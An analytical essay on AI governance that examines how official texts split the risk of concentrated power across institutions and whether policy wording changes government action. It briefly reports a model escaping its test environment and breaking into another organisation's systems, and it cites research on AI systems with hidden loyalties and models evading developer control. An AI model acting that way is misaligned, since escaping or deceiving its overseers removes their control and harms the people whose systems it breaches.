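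The zero count for AI pursuing its own goals is harder to attribute to chance, but it did not stop states from considering that risk soon afterward. California's 2023 report and Illinois's 2024 report are among the 18, and legislators in both states later passed frontier AI laws that list a model evading its developer's control as a possible source of catastrophe. They had started from a different question, how to prevent disasters caused by the most advanced models.

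## How concentration of power is split under several names

Few official lists of AI risks include concentration of power, but parts of it appear in many official texts under other names. Canadian officials wrote about "foreign dominance", drafters in Paris about "market concentration", and drafters in New Delhi about "democratizing AI resources". A different set of institutions handles each of these issues, and none of them is responsible for assessing concentration of power as a whole.

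Suppose a country's hospitals, tax office and police all use AI agents from one foreign company. The competition authority investigates the price, the health ministry asks why rural clinics can't afford the service, and the security ministry worries that the company could cut the country off. All three succeed. The price falls, the clinics get a subsidy, and the government moves everything to a new national company. The prime minister can now change the instructions of every AI agent the police use with one phone call to that company's director. Nobody was assigned to consider this kind of control, which both the subsidy and the move made easier.

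| Part of the risk | Usual name | Who deals with it | Usual remedy | What the remedy can miss or worsen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few companies dominate the market | Market concentration | Competition authorities | Blocking mergers, opening access to chips and data | Ten competing firms may all sell to the same autocrat |
| Some countries cannot get or afford AI | AI divide, democratization | Development agencies, the UN | Cheaper access, training | More countries rely on the same few suppliers |
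| A country depends on foreign systems | Sovereignty | Industry and security ministries | National companies and data centres | The government gains a supplier it can easily control |
| Leaders use AI to seize or keep power | Authoritarianism, or no name at all | Courts and parliaments, if they are able to | Limits on who can command AI systems | Prices and access stay as they were |

### The argument that it is one risk

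*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three things that would make it easier for a small group to take over a state: an AI workforce loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and exclusive access by a few people to the most useful capabilities. The paper links exclusive access to how concentrated AI development is, both between projects and inside the leading ones.

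If five developers have equally good systems, a government facing a coup attempt by conspirators at one of them can get help from the other four. If one developer is far ahead, the others may not be able to help. And if only three executives at that developer can use its strongest model, most of its own staff might not find out about the plot in time to stop it. A competition authority would consider how the gap between developers affects prices and innovation, but the gap also affects whether a coup could succeed.

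Stead and Hobbs's definition in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* covers economic, political and military power, as well as power over what people know and believe. They consider the risk extreme if AI lets a small group gain enough power to severely disempower most people, in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. This takes three steps, each of which can be achieved through different kinds of power. A company might first gain control of computing that a country cannot do without, then dictate terms to the government, and finally stay in place because the country no longer functions without its systems.

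The first step is plausible. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips.

States and companies also gain power in different ways. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes companies building on self-reinforcing advantages in data and computing, while states use surveillance and automated administration. In both cases, a few people control what an ordinary person can do.

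### The argument for keeping the parts separate

Most dominant companies never try to become dictatorships. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that "concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment". Anyone who claims that it leads to either outcome has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. Stead and Hobbs's definition supports this, since a chip monopoly meets at most the first of their three conditions.

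The remedies can also conflict. Breaking up a leading developer reduces market dominance, but it may leave several companies racing each other and more people with access to dangerous capabilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that wide diffusion also raises the question of whether anyone can monitor those capabilities. An official told only to reduce "concentration of power" would have no way to decide between these dangers.

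Specialised institutions also have clear legal tests. A competition authority can define a market, measure each firm's share of it and defend its decision in court. If it had to judge whether a merger made a coup more likely, companies would challenge every finding, and politicians could use the authority against firms they disliked.

These are good reasons to leave the parts with separate institutions, but somebody should still be responsible for the connections between the parts. Before the government in the invented country created the national company, somebody should have checked how it would affect the prime minister's power. That is a much smaller job than regulating all concentrated power, and a parliamentary committee or an audit office could do it.

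### What the official texts name

The OECD has described the risk most fully. Its expert group on AI futures had identified 38 future risks through research, discussion and a survey of its members, and was preparing a report on the ten most important, according to a meeting summary (OECD, 2024). Concentration of power is among the ten in the abstract of the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*.

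The OECD's *AI's potential futures*, a summary of the report by the same writers, connects all four parts in one paragraph. A few companies in a few countries dominate AI research and computing, which deepens inequality between countries and makes other countries dependent. Some experts fear that those companies could turn control of the market into political power and even authoritarianism. For this risk, the summary recommends fair competition, stronger regulators, technology available to all and international cooperation, which would mostly help with markets and access. It also proposes banning AI uses that severely infringe human rights, which comes closer to addressing the political part, but none of these recommendations binds a government.

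The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley, splits concentration of power between two sections. One covers the gap in AI research between rich and poor countries, and the other covers "market concentration and single points of failure". The second section explains that the market is so concentrated because a leading model is very expensive to build but each extra query costs little, so a company with more users can spread its costs more thinly. Those users also generate data for training the next model. Cloud computing was concentrated too, with three companies controlling 67% of it.

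One sentence there covers political power, warning that a few companies or governments could use AI for "manipulation, persuasion, censorship and control". Most of the proposed remedies address the other half of the section's title. Technical standards and audits would make a widely used model less likely to fail in many hospitals and banks at once. They would not make the company behind it less dominant, and a very reliable model might well attract even more customers.

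Neither section has a counterpart in the contents of the 2026 edition, and the footnote in which Bengio and colleagues disclosed their narrower scope mentions neither subject. They had probably heard the case for including concentrated power, because Davidson and Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, were in the writing group. The group may have discussed the subject under other headings.

The Paris statement of February 2025 mentions market concentration in a priority about making innovation thrive. Its wording, "avoiding market concentration driving industrial recovery and development", was already in the draft that Transformer published. Without a comma after "concentration", the phrase literally means that concentration drives industrial recovery. A separate priority covers unequal access. The closest the statement comes to a remedy for either problem is a platform to support public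 interest AI, with shared data, models and computing. This could help a small developer get started, but the signatories promised nothing about mergers or exclusive contracts, and the statement doesn't mention leaders who use AI to keep power.

A year later, the final New Delhi declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) kept access to AI as a concern but dropped market concentration. Its section "Democratizing AI Resources" is about making AI affordable and available to every country and has nothing to do with voters. The section's only action is to "take note" of a voluntary, non-binding charter on spreading AI. A country could follow the charter fully by getting a discount from an American or Chinese company, and would then depend more on that company.

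Fortune (2026) reports that many had hoped the summit would help keep AI's benefits from concentrating in a handful of American and Chinese companies. The declaration doesn't identify who holds the resources it is meant to spread. This omission may have made it easier for both the United States and China to endorse the declaration.

Competition authorities have been more specific. In July 2024, those in the EU, the UK and the United States jointly warned that a few companies could control the chips, data and expertise their rivals need, and promised to use their existing powers. Unlike summits, they can investigate and fine companies or block mergers. But they were concerned with competition and consumers, and they have no power over a government that uses AI against its own voters.

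### African strategies and speeches

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, examined how African governments write and talk about AI. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from 2023 to 2026, covering ten countries and the African Union. They also collected national strategies or policy frameworks from 13 countries and the Union. They read each document in full because the collection was too small and varied for statistical text analysis.

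The risks are divided into "proximate" ones, such as disinformation, biased algorithms and surveillance, and "structural" ones, which include concentrated power, weakened democratic accountability and advanced systems with the wrong goals. Each strategy was rated on its tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety and how specific its plans were. The speeches were sorted into three groups, from those that present AI mainly as a source of growth to those that stress ethics and regulation.

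All 14 strategies scored high on development. On safety, Nigeria and Morocco scored high, six others scored medium or medium-high, and six scored low. When the strategies addressed safety, they mostly covered proximate risks, and Iluobe and Selvan found structural ones "largely absent". They suggest this is because disinformation and privacy violations have identifiable victims and fit existing regulation, whereas concentrated power is diffuse and hard to turn into a policy. They think scarce resources, optimism about catching up and the influence of technology companies also contribute.

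The contrast between development and safety is convincing, but the finding on concentration of power is harder to check. The published ratings give each country a single safety score and don't rate structural risks separately. The structural category also includes loss of control, so a strategy could address one of these risks and neglect the other. Kenya's strategy names "platform power" and "data colonialism" as problems. These sound like market dominance and foreign dependence, yet Iluobe and Selvan mention them while describing how governments focus on proximate risks. If a researcher classifies parts of concentrated power under other headings, the problem will look more neglected than it is.

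Iluobe and Selvan also limited their sample by leaving out some material because of its language and choosing speeches in which AI was the main subject. Most African countries have no AI strategy, so the sample covers the governments that have given AI the most attention.

### Why experts worry about it more than officials do

The gap also appears outside Africa. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate the 24 risks on the MIT list over several rounds in late 2025. The experts placed power centralization among the five risks they expected to do the most severe harm by 2030. It was also one of five risks to which they gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe even if governments and companies took practical precautions. On the European panel in *Governing rapid technological change*, 55% were especially concerned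 about concentration of power and 46% about disinformation.

Power centralization is among the five risks that the fewest governance documents cover, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The comparison is rough. The Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that most of its roughly 1,000 documents are American, and a language model classified them. Researchers chose that model by comparing five models with six human reviewers on just six documents, according to CSET, the Georgetown research centre that maintains the documents. The model may also have missed texts that discuss only one part of the risk under another name.

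One explanation is that officials leave the subject to competition law. This works for part of the market. OECD research on competition in AI finds that the market for AI models has been lively, but that established firms could become entrenched in hardware and data. An authority that looks only at chatbots might therefore find little to worry about. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that how the law classifies AI determines when the law recognizes concentrated power, which is often after design choices have changed institutions. Competition law also would not apply to the American governor who replaces officials with obedient agents, because the governor could buy them at a fair price in a perfectly competitive market.

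Concentration of power is also hard to measure. Saeri and colleagues had to put different harms on one scale, so "authoritarian lock-in" shared the top level with more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They acknowledge that it might belong closer to 100 million deaths. Market shares are much easier to count, which is probably why official texts that name any part of the risk so often name market concentration. Loss of control was also hard to measure in 2023, but the British government still told an institute to develop tests for it. For concentration of power, researchers could count how many people have to approve an order before a ministry's AI agents carry it out, or check whether a court can read the agents' instructions.

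The remaining possibility is that the people who write the official texts would rather not raise concentration of power. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a paper on AI's environmental risks, argues that market concentration gives leading companies disproportionate influence over how others frame AI policy. It bases this claim largely on earlier research and does not show a company changing the wording of an official text. Governments also have interests at stake, since many want a national AI champion and all can use AI to administer and police their citizens.

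Host governments have named market concentration, unequal access and foreign dependence as problems, and the remedies can bring them investment, cheaper technology or more control. They have rarely named leaders' use of AI to keep power, which they would have to remedy by limiting themselves. Self-interest best fits this omission, but no drafting record shows a government asking for it, and officials may simply consider the issue a matter for constitutions and courts.

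## Whether the wording changes what governments do

Most official texts leave out the risk that leaders will use AI to keep power, and governments have done little about it. The omission may have held them back. Or governments may have had no wish to act and written the texts to match, in which case better wording would have changed nothing. Some omissions did not hold governments back for long. Neither California's nor Illinois's committee on AI mentioned systems with goals of their own, yet both states soon passed laws covering models that evade control.

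### What would count as proof

Suppose a ministry publishes a scope note in March that names biological weapons, and in June the government pays a laboratory to test AI models for that danger. The note may have led to the spending. But the finance ministry may have approved the funding in February, in which case the note only announced a decision already made. Or a foiled attack in January may have prompted both the note and the spending.

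To attribute the spending to the note, a researcher has to show that the note came before the decision, that officials could realistically have written something else, and that no earlier event explains both the note and the spending. The second condition is easy to forget. If every official in that ministry would have named biological weapons, replacing the drafter would have made no difference. An earlier draft that named another risk is good evidence that the drafters had a choice.

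Ideally, researchers would randomly assign different scope notes to fifty similar ministries and see what each did over the next two years, but no government is likely to agree to this. Researchers have instead counted what official documents contain, tracked attention over time, run experiments on legislators and the public, and followed individual bills through committee.

### Counting documents, tweets and statements

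In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, the political scientist Daniel Schiff (2023) coded 63 strategic documents on AI, about 2,300 pages in all, that the US federal government published from 2016 to 2020. Schiff recorded which events and statistics officials cited to show that AI needed attention. Nearly 96% of the events and 84% of the statistics concerned the economy, geopolitics, technical progress and similar subjects. Officials rarely cited the wrongful arrests, sexist hiring algorithms and self-driving car crashes that the press had covered, and they hardly mentioned the warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

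Of the 63 documents, 57 discussed the ethics of AI somewhere, almost as many as the 59 that discussed innovation, but these passages often led to no specific proposal. Schiff suggests that privacy did better than inequality because officials could imagine a technical fix for it, which is roughly what Kingdon's theory predicts.

A general commitment in an official document is therefore a poor guide to what the document proposes. The study can't show whether the documents changed anything, because Schiff did not compare them with what agencies did next. Schiff coded the documents alone, and most came from the executive branch. The results also don't cleanly separate present harms from catastrophic ones, because the coding scheme grouped misuse with the traditional concerns and grouped "value alignment", the category closest to loss of control, with the newer social ones.

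A second study, *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024), compared the weekly timing of 4.9 million public tweets about AI, 1,477 from members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles from 2017 to 2019. When public tweeting rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varied), Congress posted about 1.5 more tweets than its weekly average of 6.7, an increase of 22%. When congressional tweeting rose by one standard deviation, public tweeting increased by only about 2%. The public therefore seems to have led Congress more than the reverse.

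How people framed the subject made some difference. Public tweets about economic innovation predicted 20% more tweets from Congress on the same theme. The estimate for ethics was 13%, which could have been chance. But Congress posted only about two tweets a week on AI and ethics, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

Over the three years, the share of Congress's AI tweets that discussed ethics grew from almost none to about half, while the public's share rose only from 5 or 6% to 8%. Something other than these members of the public must have raised the subject in Congress. Official reports may have done so, but Schiff did not include them. Schiff also warns against inferring causation, since an outside event could have influenced both groups at once. Tweets about bias also don't show whether members of Congress acted on it.

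Germany adopted a national AI strategy in 2018, so researchers can compare the debate before and after it. Political scientists collected 1,035 statements about AI from newspapers, parliamentary debates and a government consultation between November 2017 and November 2019. Politicians, interest groups and experts stressed somewhat different problems and remedies in each of the three settings. Over the two years the three debates began to converge, even where people still disagreed about what to do.

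The strategy may have given everyone the same list to argue about. But people also copy each other and drop proposals that nobody takes up, so the debates might have converged without it. We can't observe how the debates in Germany would have gone without a strategy. The researchers were mainly interested in how a new policy field matures, and two years is a short time for that.

### Experiments on stories and fears

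Random assignment solves the problem of shared causes, because chance alone decides who reads which message. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment from late 2021 in which the researchers and a think tank emailed each of the roughly 7,300 American state legislators one of six versions of a message. Some versions told a story, such as the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. Others gave neutral facts, and a control version only introduced the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked on the material or signed up for a webinar.

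Emails that told legislators a story got 30% more engagement than the control email, and emails that gave facts did about as well. If 10 in 100 legislators would have responded to the control email, 13 would have responded to a story. Among legislators in both parties, emails about social and ethical effects worked as well as those about the economy and competition with China.

This weakly suggests that legislators will attend to more than the economic side of AI. The control version, which came closest to leaving a risk out, drew less interest, so mentioning a risk does seem to help. Legislators in states with no AI laws were also more likely to engage, which suggests that wording matters most before a government has settled on a view. However, a click takes little effort and commits nobody to anything, and Schiff and Schiff did not measure votes or bills. Legislators can also ignore a think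 tank's email more easily than officials can ignore their own minister's mandate.

Critics of the Bletchley summit feared that talk of extinction would distract people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments during 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risks, others read about immediate risks or benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI might do.

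People who read about existential risks rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, they also rated it as more capable of causing immediate harm, the opposite of what would be expected if existential risks distracted them from immediate ones. In the second, they thought the impact of immediate harms would be 0.4 points smaller on a ten-point scale, which does suggest distraction, but this result was borderline after correction for the number of tests and did not recur in the third and largest experiment. In all groups, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

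Hoes and Gilardi offer good evidence against the claim that frightening headlines make the public forget about bias. But Bletchley's critics also objected to how governments use their time. A person can worry about both risks at once, but officials who assign a session or a team of testers to one have less time and fewer staff for the other. Nobody has run Hoes and Gilardi's experiment on officials.

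### An Idaho bill that changed its problem

The case that comes closest to tracing wording all the way to law is from Idaho. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, follows five state AI bills through hearings and votes between 2019 and 2022. Idaho's 2019 bill dealt with software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. Its supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased, and the bill required proof that each tool was free from bias.

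One opponent, a representative of Idaho's defence lawyers, told the committee that the existing bail system was unfair to poor defendants and that bias in algorithms was only a theoretical worry. The sponsor, a Republican named Chaney, then emphasised the tools' secrecy, saying that "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box". The bill narrowly passed the committee, and legislators then removed the requirement to show that the tools were free from bias. The law, which passed unanimously, lets the public inspect documents about the tools, even where a company claims a trade secret. A court could still use a biased tool under that law, as long as the public could look up how it worked.

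The order of events fits the claim that the wording changed the outcome, and the first version of the bill proves that another text was available. It is harder to rule out that a shared cause explains both the wording and the outcome. Chaney needed votes and probably chose the problem that would win them. Legislators also doubted that anyone could certify software as free from bias. The new wording was therefore partly a result of the opposition, though it still determined which duty survived.

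Bills in Colorado and Illinois show a similar pattern. In 2019, an Illinois law that made employers tell applicants about AI in video interviews passed with support from both parties. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment that asked some employers to report applicants' race. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers passed on a party-line vote. Yet in a survey of state legislators that began in December 2021, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, though only 129 legislators replied, about 2% of those invited. The parties could agree on the general wording even though they had split over bills that specified the harm.

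Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law. Their sample would exclude any bill that failed because its sponsor insisted on the word "bias," and wording might have mattered most in such cases.

### How companies influence the list

The head of the American Bail Coalition was one of the strongest supporters of the Idaho bill. His industry stood to lose from software that could help replace bail. He told legislators that transparency was the most important part, whether or not anyone could solve racial bias. The bail industry thus helped define the problem that the law addressed.

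AI companies have many more ways to do this. In early 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* Experts named agenda-setting as a channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, lobbying and other advocacy in 13, and influence over academic research in 10. They described company workshops on which harms matter most, and arguments that regulation would make America lose a race with China. One expert thought that the attention to generated text and images let policing and surveillance escape notice.

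Companies offer their own safety practices as the starting point for rules, and the drafters of the EU code used them that way. Interviewees also described attempts to narrow the EU's AI Act through its definitions, by raising the computing threshold for advanced models and widening an exemption for open-source ones. Such changes can exempt a company from the law without anyone having to argue that its models are safe.

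The figure of 15 out of 17 is weaker evidence than it looks. Wei and colleagues showed interviewees a table of possible channels that included agenda-setting and asked which mattered. The list may have prompted some of the answers, as in the Pew poll on the 2008 election. Anonymity may have made the interviewees more candid, but it also prevents readers from checking their examples. Nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models took part. Most of the interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

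Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they defined 27 mechanisms by which companies capture regulation and found 249 instances in 100 news articles published around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. The most common justification they found for weaker rules was that regulation stifles innovation.

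News articles are an odd source for studying influence over drafts, because a successful edit may never be reported. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. They also repeat a claim that the EU code became weaker at every stage until protections for human rights were optional, but the final text was stronger than the third draft on investigating other risks.

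Written comments leave a better record. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 American federal proposals and requests for information about AI to find out whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. Companies cited less than most other commenters. Among comments of the same length, those from universities had 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, and those from civil society groups had 2.3 times as many. Trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited laws and government sources far more often than the companies did.

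So if companies shape the list of risks, they probably do it elsewhere, in private meetings or through lobbyists. Wei and colleagues cite an estimate that industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. Tran and colleagues did not test whether any comment changed a rule, and they left out more than 10,000 short comments, mostly from individuals. They summarise research on 854 other federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agency references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency can quote a comment mainly to protect itself in court, so a mention in the final document is weak evidence that the comment influenced the rule.

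### The turn towards catastrophic risk in 2026

In February 2026, 86 countries signed a declaration in New Delhi that did not contain the word "risk". Over the following months, government attention to catastrophic risk grew in a country whose officials had been among the most hostile to discussing it, which suggests that summit texts do not control what governments pay attention to.

In June an American executive order set out a framework for giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order called the framework voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Companies could tell very little from the word "voluntary" about what the government would do. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump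 Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the resulting system as licensing in practice.

President Trump's own language changed later, and it would be a mistake to treat any one of his phrases as the policy. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). The export controls had come three months earlier, so officials had already acted on dangerous models when the president dismissed the worst fears about them. Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) reported that by early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that he opposed robust regulation, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

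That November the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. China too had endorsed the New Delhi text. The essay has no legal force, but a party journal of that rank is unlikely to print such a warning by accident.

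Elections explain some changes of this kind well. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) gives the example of the United States, which revoked Biden's order on AI and turned its safety institute into a centre for standards and innovation after the administration changed in 2025. The wording and the work changed together because voters had changed the government. The new mandate may still have mattered as the way the new government instructed the institute's staff. But an election cannot explain why the same administration intervened against a company's models in June 2026. The midterm elections in November might explain a softer tone in Washington that autumn, but they would not explain a softer tone in Beijing.

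Growing capabilities are a better explanation, because they affected both governments at once. At the rate the UN's scientific panel reported, AI agents' capacity for software tasks would have grown by 50 to 100 per cent in the four months from the New Delhi summit to June. A model had also escaped from its test environment that year and broken into another organisation's systems. Officials who learn of such developments do not need a summit declaration to recognise the problem.

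But the New Delhi declaration was non-binding, so its failure to hold back attention is weak evidence about texts that give an institution its tasks. Earlier texts may also have helped in 2026. Governments and companies at Bletchley had agreed on testing new models before release, and by June the United States institute for such tests was more than two years old. When officials became worried, they had a remedy ready, as Kingdon would expect. Most of the studies above would not detect an effect that takes three years to appear and comes through an institution that has since changed its name.

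The turn was also selective, since officials acted on dangerous capabilities but took no similar action on discrimination or job loss. A government had just shown that it could take a company's best models off the market without a licensing law, which bears on the risk of concentrated power. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* warns that proposals for governing AI rarely consider the regulator as a threat. Whatever the merits of the June decision, a less scrupulous government could use the same power against a developer that refused to serve it.

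### Where a text still limited action

Wording most clearly affects other texts. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) finds that younger, wealthier and Democratic-leaning states lead on AI legislation. That may explain why California, New York and Illinois all passed frontier AI laws, but not why the three laws define catastrophe in almost the same words. New York's legislators had first drafted their own version, so an alternative was available. Companies wanted uniform rules, which partly explains the similarity, but they wanted those rules to match a definition already written in California.

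Mandates also limit what institutions do about problems that everyone can see. The UN panel, for example, is not allowed to prescribe remedies. The British institute's work on bias is a better test of whether wording matters than its work on loss of control, which more capable models would have made attractive anyway. Ministers removed bias from the institute's remit in 2025, and hiring software had not suddenly improved in a way that would explain the decision.

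Even the American intervention in June depended on older wording. Congress had passed no law for licensing AI models, so officials used export control law, which is meant to regulate what leaves the country. That law gives a government a reason to act against a model that foreign attackers could misuse, but it is little help to an official worried about a biased hiring tool, or about an American agency that relies on AI agents nobody else can inspect.
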